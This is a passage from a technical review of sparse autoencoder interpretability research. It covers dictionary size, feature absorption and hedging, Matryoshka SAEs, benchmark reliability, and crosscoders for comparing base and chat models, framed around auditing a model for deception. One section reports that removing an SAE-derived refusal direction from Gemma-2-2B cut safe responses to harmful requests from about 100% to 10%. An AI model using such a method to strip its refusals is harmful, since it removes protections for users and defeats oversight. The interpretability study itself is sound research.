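In Leask and colleagues' eight GPT-2 SAEs, error fell with every doubling of dictionary size, from 2.72 at 768 latents to 1.14 at 98,304. The gains shrank from 18% for the first doubling to 6% for the last. The SAEs show no point where the benefits of a larger dictionary run out, which one might expect to see if there were a right size.

In theory, splitting can continue until nearly every data point has its own latent. The calculation for the blue square applies to any data point that activates two latents pointing in different directions. Dorrell shows that a new latent aligned with such a point could reconstruct it equally well with a smaller L1 penalty. Splitting stops sooner if many data points lie along the same few lines from the SAE's constant offset. Dorrell trained an SAE with 30 latents on data arranged in a cross, and it used only four, one for each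 arm. Splitting also stops sooner under a stronger sparsity penalty, because correcting small remaining errors then adds more to the penalty than it removes from the reconstruction error.

The results of *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) fit this account. The paper compares the problem to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. Its experiment used small networks trained on an artificial task with a known, limited number of meaningful features, and SAEs with half to 16 times as many latents as the network had hidden neurons. With a moderate sparsity penalty, the number of features found levelled off as the SAEs got larger. With a weak penalty, it kept growing at every size tested, and with a very strong one, the SAEs found almost nothing. The number of latents in use is therefore a poor estimate of how many features a model has, unless the penalty is about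 right.

A lower loss doesn't prove that the finer latents are real either. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes artificial data on which a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower loss (combined error and penalty) than the best dictionary of two latents.

Latents may become more specific only slowly as the dictionary grows. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports that making the dictionary eight times larger in GPT-2 small SAEs raised the share of latents that respond to just one token from 0.8% to 1.48%.

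It matters to an auditor whether extra latents represent rare features or finer versions of common ones. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) treats this as a problem of how to allocate a limited number of latents. If every feature is a single direction that is either present or absent, the best use of each extra latent is to represent the most common feature that still lacks one. A dictionary of N latents would then contain the N most common features.

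Concepts that form curves or surfaces can upset this pattern, because covering a common curve more finely may lower the loss by more than learning a rare feature. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), and the loss on each curved feature falls as n^−β when n latents cover it. If β is less than α, the number of features found grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a dictionary ten times larger would find only about 5.4 times as many features. In one simulation, a single very common curved feature took up most of the dictionary, and an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

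It is unclear whether real SAEs waste latents in this way. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points around a circle, the loss kept falling as dozens of latents divided up the circle. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, adding latents soon stopped reducing the loss. They don't know which case better matches the concepts in a language model.

### Evidence that features last

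Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic about large dictionaries. They assume that a model builds each representation from at most K features on a fixed list. They prove that, under certain conditions, larger dictionaries recover more of that list, starting with the most common features. On this theory, a larger dictionary should keep most of what a smaller one found and add rarer features.

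Their reasoning also provides an argument against composition. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" can describe either one alone or both together. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day could save effort by inventing the word "sidewalktree", but would then need a second word meaning "without the sidewalk" to describe a tree on its own.

The same objection applies to the blue squares. Nine combined latents are enough only because every object in the example has one colour and one shape, both at full strength. A faintly blue square would need a different mixture of the two directions, which the "blue square" latent can't provide. Peng and colleagues prove that the list is unique by assuming that features occur in all combinations and that their strengths vary freely. How much composition to expect in a real model therefore depends on how independently its concepts vary.

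Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents and found three results that fit it:

- About 70% of the latents in SAEs of roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every one of five larger sizes.
- SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26 to 59% of their latents. For principal component analysis, an older way of finding the main directions in data, the overlap was mostly zero and never above 15%.
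- For word prefixes, places and species, the two largest sizes were best at recovering both broad and narrow concepts. Some broad concepts became harder to find as the dictionary grew, then returned at larger sizes.

Peng and colleagues' 70% is the share of a small dictionary's latents that survive in larger ones, while Leask and colleagues' 43% is the share of a larger dictionary's latents that are missing from a smaller one. The two figures are compatible. If a dictionary doubled in size and kept every old latent, half of its latents would still be new.

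The return of broad concepts is harder to reconcile with Dorrell's proof that an optimal dictionary can't keep a broad latent alongside a narrower one that fires only when the broad one does. Different training objectives may explain this. Dorrell's includes an L1 penalty, which penalizes firing a second latent. Peng and colleagues' theory allows up to K active latents without penalty, so a broad latent can fire alongside a narrow one if the total stays within K. The choice of K is therefore important, and nobody knows the right value for a real model.

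These results weaken the idea that a larger dictionary simply replaces broad latents with narrow ones. They are less persuasive as evidence of a single correct list of features, because about 30% of the small dictionaries' latents did not persist in the larger ones, and a shared bias could explain some of the agreement, as it could between seeds. The results also come from embeddings of whole texts, which may behave differently from the single-token activations that most SAEs for language models decompose.

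### Choosing a size for the task

Leask and colleagues doubt that any one dictionary size is right, so they recommend trying several to see which suits the task. They used single latents to classify text on eight datasets, for tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews and identifying the language. Accuracy changed irregularly with dictionary size, and the pattern differed between datasets, so a general rule for choosing a size would be difficult to find.

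Karvonen and colleagues found a clearer tradeoff when they compared SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better, and their latents were easier to explain. But most types of SAE got worse at isolating concepts as they got larger. In one test, the researchers removed a few latents to stop a classifier from relying on gender, as it had learned to do, when predicting someone's profession. This worked less well in larger dictionaries, probably because splitting had spread the concept over more latents. Larger dictionaries still did worse when the researchers removed more latents.

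A medium-sized dictionary sometimes works best. *Med-SegLens* (2026), a study of models that outline structures in medical images, tried dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times as large as the activations and found the best balance at 16. The smallest dictionary had broad latents that were hard to interpret, while the largest had fragmented concepts and many dead latents.

Choosing a dictionary size by task works when there is a way to check the result. For example, an auditor with labelled examples of deception can compare dictionaries and pick the one whose latents best separate those examples. There is no such test when the auditor is searching for unknown problems, and a size that works well for known kinds of deception may be wrong for them.

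### Several levels in one dictionary

Another option is to keep broad and narrow latents together. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, do this with a dictionary that contains smaller dictionaries, like a set of Russian dolls. Their main SAE for Gemma-2-2B has 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 must reconstruct the activation on their own, and so must the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. Leaving out a small term that revives dead latents, the loss adds up the errors at all five sizes:

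L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. In the colour example, a first level with six latents would have no room for nine combinations, so it would have to learn the separate colours and shapes. Those latents would have to keep firing whatever came later, because the first level's error counts in full. Combined latents at later levels would then have nothing left to explain.

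Bussmann and colleagues compared Matryoshka SAEs with ordinary BatchTopK SAEs at 40 active latents per token. A Matryoshka SAE needed one latent on average to identify a word's first letter, while a BatchTopK SAE needed three. Matryoshka SAEs also showed much less feature absorption, but they explained 70% of the variance instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train.

In Karvonen and colleagues' tests on Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs were the only type that generally became better at isolating concepts as the dictionary grew. This advantage often disappeared with more than 200 active latents per token. On the smaller Pythia-160M, Matryoshka SAEs did no better at removing unwanted links such as the one between gender and profession.

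Other designs build in the hierarchy more explicitly. *Digging Deeper* (2026) describes an SAE in which each top-level latent has its own small dictionary of narrower latents, which can contribute only when that top-level latent, their parent, is active. This doesn't guarantee that parent and child are related in meaning. *Tree SAE* (Cao, 2026) shows that firing patterns alone often pair unrelated concepts, and also requires parent and child to be linked in how they reconstruct the activation. This method found more genuine parent-child pairs than existing SAEs did.

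With any of these designs, an auditor could check a broad "deception" latent and narrower related ones in the same dictionary. But the researcher still has to choose the levels. Bussmann and colleagues fixed their five sizes before training, and a concept that falls between two levels could still be split or merged.

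## Why does a feature fail to fire where its label says it should?

A broad latent that remains in a large dictionary can still fail to fire on some inputs that fit its label, because narrower latents fire there instead. This failure is called feature absorption. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named it in *A is for Absorption* and traced one instance in detail.

### A latent for "starts with S"

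They chose the task of naming a word's first letter, which has a known answer for every word. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few worked examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then a new word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the new word, then looked for the SAE latent that best matched each probe. The SAEs came from the Gemma Scope collection.

In one SAE for layer 3, with about 16,000 latents and 59 active per token, latent 6510 seemed to represent "starts with S". It had an F1 score of 0.81 out of 1, which combines precision (the share of its firings that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases on which it fires). In a sample prompt, it fired on every S-word except "short", although the model could spell "short" and the probe classified it correctly. Latent 1085 fired there instead. It responds to variants of "short", including "SHORT",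 and anyone inspecting it would probably label it "short".

But latent 1085 also carries some spelling information. Its cosine similarity with the "starts with S" probe is only 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. Yet it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510 normally would.

To find out which latent affected the model's output, Chanin and colleagues set the latents to zero one at a time on the word "short" and measured how much the model's raw score for the letter S fell relative to its average score for the other letters. Zeroing latent 1085 lowered this relative score by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect close to 0.5. They then removed the spelling component (the probe's direction) from latent 1085 and repeated the test. Zeroing the rest of the latent had no significant effect, so the spelling component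 caused the drop.

Gaps like this one could also make edits unreliable. In another experiment, Chanin and colleagues switched off the latent for a word's true first letter and switched on the latent for a different one. With the best SAEs, these edits changed the model's answer substantially on average, but they worked completely on some words and not at all on others.

### How sparsity creates the gap

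A small example shows the cause. The parent feature, "starts with S", has direction p, and the child feature, "short", has direction c, where p and c are perpendicular unit vectors. The parent is active on 25% of tokens, and the child is active on 5%, only when the parent is. The activation is therefore p on 20% of tokens, p + c on 5%, and zero on the other 75%.

Two latents can represent this exactly in two ways:

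| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder direction of the parent latent | p | p |
| Decoder direction of the child latent | c | (p + c)/√2 |
| Parent and child values on p | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Parent and child values on p + c | 1 and 1 | 0 and √2 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Expected L1 | 0.20 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30 | 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.414 = 0.27 |
| Expected L0 | 0.20 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30 | 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 |

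Absorption costs nothing in accuracy, so even a very small sparsity penalty favours it. Training can also reach it gradually. If the child latent takes over a fraction δ of the parent's contribution, the expected L1 is

0.20 + 0.05 × (1 − δ + √(1 + δ²))

This falls steadily from 0.30 at δ = 0 to 0.27 at δ = 1, so every small step towards absorption lowers the loss. Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result for an SAE that doesn't rescale the merged direction to length 1. In that case the loss falls further, to 0.25.

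A four-latent SAE trained on artificial data with these frequencies recovered all four features when they were independent. When the child could appear only with the parent, the parent latent stopped firing on examples containing the child. TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, but absorption still frees one of their k slots for another latent. A BatchTopK SAE trained on similar data showed the same pattern.

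Absorption can also be partial. When the parent's strength varied in the artificial data, the parent latent still fired weakly on some of the child's cases. With the child present, the latent's value was 0.22 when the parent's strength was 1, but zero when the strength dropped to 0.75. Absorption can happen even without a strict hierarchy. When 5% of the child's appearances came without the parent, the parent latent's value still fell from 1.00 to 0.67 whenever parent and child were both active.

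The "blue square" latents in large dictionaries lower the L1 penalty in the same way, but here the parent latent remains and still looks like a latent for the whole concept. Its decoder direction is p with or without the gap, so comparing decoders would show a perfect match between a latent that fires on "short" and one that doesn't. The gap is in the encoder, which changes from p to p − c. Those two directions have a cosine of 0.71, just above the usual threshold of 0.7, but with two absorbed children the cosine would drop to 0.58. Checking encoders as well, as Paulo and Belrose do, would therefore detect only the larger gaps in this example.

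### Measuring absorption

To measure how common such gaps are, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate, which they calculate for each letter in four steps:

1. Find the main latents for the letter. There may be several, for instance one for capital L and one for lower-case l. They count an extra latent if adding it to a classifier raises F1 by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent.
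3. For each of these words, estimate the effect of removing each active latent. The word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0.
4. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly.

They set the thresholds by inspecting examples and report that a fairly wide range of values would give similar results. For instance, the lead over the runner-up could be anywhere from 0.5 to 3.0.

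The rate is probably too low because it leaves out words on which a main latent fires weakly, as in partial absorption, and words on which two or more latents share the absorbed direction. The measurement also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then, the model has copied the spelling information to the position where it will give its answer, so removing a latent at the original word has little effect.

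For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues adapted the measure to detect partial and shared absorption and to work at every layer. Chanin and colleagues describe such a version, which calculates how much each latent contributes to the activation's component along the probe direction, rather than removing latents. A word counts as absorbed if the main latents supply less than one threshold share of that component and a few other latents together supply more than a second threshold. This method is faster and catches more cases, but it doesn't test whether the model uses the absorbed information.

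Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of Gemma Scope SAEs and SAEs they trained themselves, some of them TopK, on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The absorption rate rose with dictionary size and sparsity and differed widely between letters. In SAEBench, absorption also increased with dictionary size and decreased as more latents could fire.

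Longer training is unlikely to fix absorption, because absorption lowers the training loss. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens often scored better on absorption than reference SAEs trained on 500 million. An SAE that is stable across seeds can still have features that fail to fire where their labels say they should. ReLU SAEs were the most stable type in two of the comparisons between seeds, but every other type in SAEBench had less absorption.

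### Why inspection misses the gaps

People usually label a latent by looking at the text on which it fires most strongly, which checks the label's precision but not its recall. If all the strongest examples for latent 6510 are S-words, "starts with S" describes well when it fires. The word "short" can't appear among those examples, because the latent doesn't fire on it. Finding such misses requires testing the latent on a separate list of S-words.

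Checking random text where a latent is silent doesn't help much in finding the cases it misses. Suppose 8% of tokens start with S, and a latent fires on 95% of those and on nothing else. Only about one in 230 of the tokens where it is silent would start with S, so a random sample of 50 would have about a 20% chance of including even one. An automatic score that compares firing text with random silent text has the same weakness.

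Sparser SAEs make these failures more common. Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in Gemma Scope SAEs with few active latents, and the reverse in those with many. The latents that look cleanest in their top examples may therefore miss the most cases. On average, no SAE's first-letter latents matched the probes' F1 score.

Absorption also occurs outside spelling. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on a small model of children's stories. With 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents. Its top examples would still have suggested a latent for female words in general. The researchers noticed the gap because they could compare it with the latent in the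 smaller dictionary.

### When the dictionary is too small

Absorption gets worse in larger dictionaries, but small dictionaries have a different problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call feature hedging (*Feature Hedging*, 2025). When an SAE has a latent for one feature but not for a correlated feature, it can reduce its error by mixing some of the second feature into the first one's latent.

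The example with p and c shows why. Suppose the SAE has only one latent, whose direction lies at an angle θ from p towards c, and that its value is the activation's component along that direction. The expected squared error is

0.20 sin²θ + 0.05 (1 − sin 2θ)

The first term is the error when the parent appears alone, and the second when both appear. A latent that represents only the parent (θ = 0) has an expected error of 0.050. The error is lowest, at 0.038, when the angle is about 13 degrees and the latent contains roughly a quarter as much of c as of p. Chanin and colleagues found about the same proportion when they trained a one-latent SAE on such data. A stronger L1 penalty did not help, because adding some of c doesn't make the latent fire on any more tokens.

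A latent can also miss cases if its feature and another tend not to occur together. The latent picks up a negative component of the other feature, so its value drops whenever that feature is present and may fall below the level needed to fire.

The two problems differ in several ways:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Latents available | One for each feature | None for one of the features |
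| Relation between the features | One implies the other | Any correlation, positive or negative |
| Effect on the broader latent | Encoder changes, decoder does not | Both change in the same way |
| Gets worse when the dictionary is | Larger | Smaller |

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents had been hedging, they should lose some of the directions that the new latents cover. The researchers measured how far the old latents moved along those directions and subtracted the movement expected by chance. In one case, they added a single latent, which learned to fire on HTML code that loads style sheets. The old latent that changed most fired on "rel", an attribute used mainly in such code.

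On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much more severe in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as dictionaries grew but was still present at 65,536 latents, the largest size tested. An auditor can therefore reduce one problem by changing the dictionary size, but doing so will probably worsen the other.

### When too few latents can fire

The number of latents that can fire at once (L0) also matters. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained BatchTopK SAEs with 50 latents on artificial data made from 50 features, with 11 active on average. With an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered the features exactly. With an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features but many were still correct. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features.

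When L0 is too low, training produces latents that mix correlated features, because these reduce the error more than pure latents do. With only five active latents for 11 features, a dictionary of the true features had a mean squared error of 4.88, while the dictionary that training found had an error of 2.73. In a smaller experiment with a true L0 of 2, an SAE that started at the correct features moved away from them when trained with an L0 of 1.8. Comparing SAEs by their accuracy at a given sparsity, a standard test for new designs, can therefore favour the wrong dictionary.

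Latents learned with too low an L0 are hard to correct later in training. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started with L0 too low and raised it to 11 during training, many latents stayed wrong, but starting too high and lowering it worked.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, but one proposed way to estimate it is to measure the average similarity between latents in a dictionary. Latents that contain parts of the same features point in more similar directions, so this average should be lowest near the right L0, as it was in the artificial data. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the average similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs also did best at an L0 near 200 on a set of more than 100 classification tasks that used only a few latents each. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, including the one with latent 6510.

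The figure of 200 is only a rough guide. For one layer of Gemma, the similarity hardly changed over a wide range of higher values, so the check is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the best one. A single L0 may also not suit every latent, since at 750 some latents seemed to become purer while others became more mixed. The best first-letter latents in Gemma Scope came from SAEs with a lower L0, roughly 25 to 100, and Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50 to 150 as a compromise between tasks.

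A higher L0 may also make a dictionary less reproducible, as Gerasimov and colleagues found when they raised k. If the true L0 is near 200, a dictionary with a lower L0 could be more reproducible but represent the model's features less accurately, because an L0 limit that is too low rewards mixing features together in every run.

### Matryoshka SAEs

The main remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, whose nested levels must each reconstruct the activation without help from the later ones. For example, the first level might contain the latent for "starts with S" and a later level the one for "short". If the parent latent doesn't fire on "short", the first level misses p on 5% of tokens, which adds 0.05 to its expected error. Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty by only a few hundredths of the sparsity coefficient λ, which was 0.00003 in the four-feature experiment, so it now increases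 the total loss.

On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05 for their Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. In the model of children's stories, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for Lily and Sue, and its latent for female names did not have those gaps. Matryoshka SAEs take longer to train and explain slightly less variance, but at higher L0, replacing the model's activations with their reconstructions harmed its predictions about as little as using other SAEs' reconstructions did.

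Chanin and colleagues argue that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. The first level is in effect a small SAE, so it has the same problem as the one-latent SAE above. It has no latent for "short", and it can lower its error from 0.050 to 0.038 by tilting the "starts with S" latent towards "short".

They also propose balancing absorption and hedging by giving the smaller levels less weight in the loss. Absorption subtracts some of the child's direction from the parent latent's encoder, while hedging adds some, so the right mixture could cancel the two effects. On artificial data with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level gave an almost perfect result.

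For Gemma-2-2B, the researchers trained SAEs with five levels, from 128 to 32,768 latents, using ten seeds for each weighting. Giving each level about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger level worked best on several measures, including feature splitting and classification with a few latents, and absorption remained low. But they found that a single weight can't always balance the two effects for every feature.

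Nested levels also don't ensure a second run finds the same features, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out. They encourage the first latents to be general, but many sets of latents could meet that requirement.

### Are the benchmark scores reliable?

Much of the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs comes from SAEBench. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checks six of the benchmark's tests and recommends dropping two, both of which had favoured Matryoshka SAEs. One is spurious correlation removal, the test with gender and professions. The other is targeted probe perturbation, which deletes the latents for one class and checks whether classifiers for other classes still work.

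Both tests failed basic checks. When Chanin ran the second test five times on the same SAE, deleting 50 latents each time, the standard deviation of the scores was 23% of their mean. With 500 latents deleted, scores on both tests got worse as SAEs trained for longer. On artificial data, the first test ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

These results also weaken some of the evidence that larger dictionaries isolate concepts less well, because Karvonen and colleagues based that conclusion partly on the gender test.

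The most reliable test was a version of classification with a few latents that uses 113 datasets. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso supported an L0 near 200 with tasks drawn from the same earlier work, so that result is better supported. Even this test did not reliably separate similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three seeds each, and on several SAEBench scores a different variant ranked first for each seed, so small differences between similar SAEs are often noise.

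Chanin, a co-author of both SAEBench and the original absorption metric, left the absorption score out of the audit on the grounds that it diagnoses one specific failure rather than measuring general quality. The audit is therefore not evidence for or against the fall from 0.49 to 0.05. A difference that large is unlikely to be noise, and the theory predicts its direction. But the score covers only first letters, so a Matryoshka SAE that does well on it could still have latents for concepts such as deception that fail to fire where they should.

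## Do features carry over when the model is updated?

So far the base model has stayed the same and only the SAE has changed. A new version of the model produces different activations for the same text, so an auditor with a working "deception" latent must check whether it still works. An update can affect it in three ways:

- The direction may move. If the new version represents deception along a direction 30 degrees away from the old one, the old latent picks up only 87% of the feature's strength (the cosine of 30 degrees).
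- The direction may stay the same but become active on different text. For example, a direction that was active only for lying characters in fiction might become active when the model itself plans to lie.
- The label may stop fitting. It describes the text on which the latent fired in the old version, so either of the other changes can make it wrong.

Most studies of model updates reconstruct the new version's activations with the old SAE and measure how much accuracy drops. A good reconstruction shows that the old SAE's directions, taken together, still cover the new activations, but not that each latent fires on the same text as before or that its label still fits.

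### From a pretrained model to a chat model

A pretrained model only continues text. Chat tuning trains it further to answer users and refuse some requests. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on both versions of several models, then applied each SAE to the other version.

The old SAE worked almost as well as the new one on two of the three model pairs. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) gives the figures for Mistral-7B. The pretrained model's SAE preserved 98.85% of the chat model's ability to predict text, compared with 99.01% for the chat model's own SAE. These percentages make the SAEs' errors look small, because 0% corresponds to the loss after setting all the activations to zero, which was 10.37 compared with the normal 1.70. The pretrained model's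 SAE raised the loss by roughly 0.10, and the chat model's own by roughly 0.09.

The old SAEs could not reconstruct some unusually large activations, mostly at the marker that opens a text and at line breaks. These occurred on less than 1% of tokens, and Kissane and colleagues left them out of the main results. Transfer also failed for the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much during chat tuning. Fine-tuning the old Mistral SAE on 5 million tokens enabled it to reconstruct the large activations and gave about the same accuracy as training a new SAE on 800 million tokens. Kissane and colleagues did not check whether the fine-tuned latents were as easy to interpret.

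A small loss in prediction can also hide new features, which may be the ones an auditor most wants to find. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which introduced the SAE collection of that name, found that SAEs trained on pretrained Gemma 2 models also worked on a chat version, but that reconstruction suffered more than prediction. The paper suggests that chat tuning mostly changes the strength of old features and adds some new ones that have little effect on predicting the next token.

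In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing the text. They trained TopK SAEs on six pretrained models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Switching from web text to chat text, with the model unchanged, raised the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model as well added only 2 to 3%. Much of the apparent damage from an update may therefore come from testing an SAE on a kind of text that was rare in its training data.

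Galichin and colleagues then compared which latents fired on the 13 to 17% of tokens where the two versions' activations differed most. Of all the latents that fired in either version on such a token, only 10 to 50% fired in both. With 100 latents active in each version, that means 18 to 67 in common. The SAEs still captured much of what was specific to the chat model's activations, so they conclude that chat tuning mostly uses existing directions in new ways, which they call feature drift. Some of the turnover may have a simpler cause, since a TopK SAE can replace one latent with another after a small change in the activation.

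Their case study of refusal is stronger evidence. In Gemma-2-2B, they found that only 5 of the 64 latents whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless requests were the same in the pretrained and chat models. They then combined the chat model's 64 latents to approximate the direction that controls refusal. Removing this approximation from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as removing the true refusal direction did. Removing an approximation built from the pretrained model's 64 latents cut it only to about 70%.

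Both sets of latents came from one SAE, trained only on the pretrained model. So the directions that mattered for refusal were already in the dictionary, but selecting latents by their activity in the pretrained model would have yielded mostly the wrong ones. The SAE's directions also don't fully explain refusal, because their best combination had a cosine of only 0.51 with the true refusal direction.

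### How a crosscoder compares two versions

An SAE trained on the old version has no latents for directions that only the new version uses. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one dictionary from both versions. Lindsey and colleagues introduced it in 2024, and it has become the main tool for comparing versions of a model. It works in four steps:

1. Run both models on the same text and record both activations for each token.
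2. Pass the two activations through an encoder that produces a single list of latent values, f, nearly all of them zero.
3. Rebuild each activation from this list. Every latent j has one decoder direction for the pretrained model and another for the chat model:

   x̂_pre = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ_pre + b_pre

   x̂_chat = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ_chat + b_chat

4. After training, compare the lengths of each latent's two directions. If the pretrained model has no use for a latent, its direction there should shrink to nothing.

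The usual score for the last step is the relative norm difference:

Δⱼ = ½ · (1 + (‖dⱼ_chat‖ − ‖dⱼ_pre‖) / max(‖dⱼ_chat‖, ‖dⱼ_pre‖))

The relative norm difference compares the lengths of a latent's decoder directions in the pretrained and chat models. It is 0 if only the pretrained model uses the latent, 1 if only the chat model does, and 0.5 if the two directions are equally long. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) count a latent as shared if its value is between 0.4 and 0.6, and as chat-only if it is above 0.9.

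Latents don't need to be matched, because latent 500 is the same latent for both models. But the score compares only lengths, so a latent can count as shared even if its two directions differ. A crosscoder also can't show directly that a feature now fires on different text, because both models share one value of f for each token. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now fires on different text.

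### When shared latents look new

Early crosscoders also classified many shared latents as chat-only. Minder and colleagues traced this to the sparsity penalty, which charges each latent for the lengths of both directions:

λ Σⱼ fⱼ (‖dⱼ_pre‖ + ‖dⱼ_chat‖)

One resulting error is complete shrinkage, in which the penalty reduces a feature's pretrained direction to zero even though the pretrained model has the feature. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the pretrained model, so its score should be 0.85. If the latent's value is 1, the penalty shortens each direction by λ/2 when the total loss is minimized. With λ = 0.6, the chat direction's length falls to 0.7 and the pretrained direction's length falls to zero. The score becomes 1, so the feature wrongly appears to be new in the chat model.

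The other error is latent decoupling, in which two latents replace one shared latent. One has a direction only in the pretrained model, and the other only in the chat model. If they fire on the same text, their combined penalty equals that of the shared latent, so training doesn't favor the shared one. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with a cosine similarity of 1.

They developed a test called latent scaling to detect both errors. It takes a supposedly chat-only latent and finds the multiple of its contribution that best fits the pretrained model's activations. It then does the same for the chat model and divides the first multiple by the second. A ratio near 0 suggests that the latent is specific to the chat model, while a ratio near 1 means that both models contain it about equally. Applying the test separately to what the crosscoder reconstructed and what it missed shows which error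 occurred, because decoupled features appear in the first and shrunken features in the second.

Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents in a crosscoder trained with the L1 penalty on Gemma-2-2B failed this test. The proposed correction is to train with BatchTopK instead. This removes the penalty on length, and splitting a shared latent in two now uses two of the limited number of active latents. Most of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed.

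Minder and colleagues also tested whether latents with higher scores matter more for chat behaviour. They added latents to the pretrained model's activations, ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result, and measured how close the output came to the chat model's. Among the 3,176 highest-scoring latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder, the higher-scoring half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's output near the start of a response, and the lower-scoring half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the higher-scoring half did no better than the lower-scoring half.

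The chat-only latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder included several for different reasons to refuse and one for false statements by the user. An auditor could use a list of these latents as a first guide to what chat tuning added, but the list would be incomplete, because the crosscoder closed only 59% of the gap over full responses even with all its latents.

### Following features through training

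Reinforcement learning on maths problems seems to change few features substantially. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained one TopK SAE on activations pooled from 13 checkpoints of a small Qwen model, then measured how each latent's average value changed. Only about ten latents changed substantially. The largest change was more than four times as large at layer 27 as at layer 6.

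The latents that grew stronger fired on arithmetic symbols, formatting marks and breaks between steps. Adding their directions to the original model raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5% to 19%, close to the 17.5% reached after training. The share of correct answers regardless of format rose only modestly. So reinforcement learning mainly made the model use its existing layout features more often, although a longer run also improved its reasoning somewhat. Because the SAE's directions were fixed, the method would not directly show whether the model's own directions had rotated.

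Pretraining changes features much more. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) used crosscoders to compare Pythia checkpoints and found a shift from latents for particular word fragments to latents for grammatical categories. The shift continued after the model's accuracy had levelled off, so features can change even when test scores are stable. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) trained an SAE on the final version of the matrix that turns Pythia-160M's last activation into a score for each possible token, but the SAE failed on early checkpoints.

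A feature's firing pattern can settle earlier in training than its direction. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate SAEs at seven checkpoints of two Pythia models and matched latents by how similarly they fired on the same tokens. They identified about 50 long-lasting latents in each model. By step 1,000 of 143,000, these latents already fired much as they would at the end, but their decoder directions were almost unrelated to the final ones. Putting the step-1,000 directions into the final SAEs for Pythia-160M raised the loss by 0.96, about as much as removing the latents (0.90). An auditor's label from an early checkpoint could therefore still apply to the final model even if the direction from that checkpoint was useless for editing it.

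This study covers only latents that fire on at least 0.5% of tokens. A rare "deception" latent would not be among them.

### Has the model changed, or only the SAE?

Stecher and colleagues' results also don't separate changes in the model from ordinary disagreement between SAEs. Each SAE was trained for only 4,000 steps, and short training makes dictionaries less similar. But short training affects every checkpoint, so it doesn't easily explain why the directions became steadily more like the final ones.

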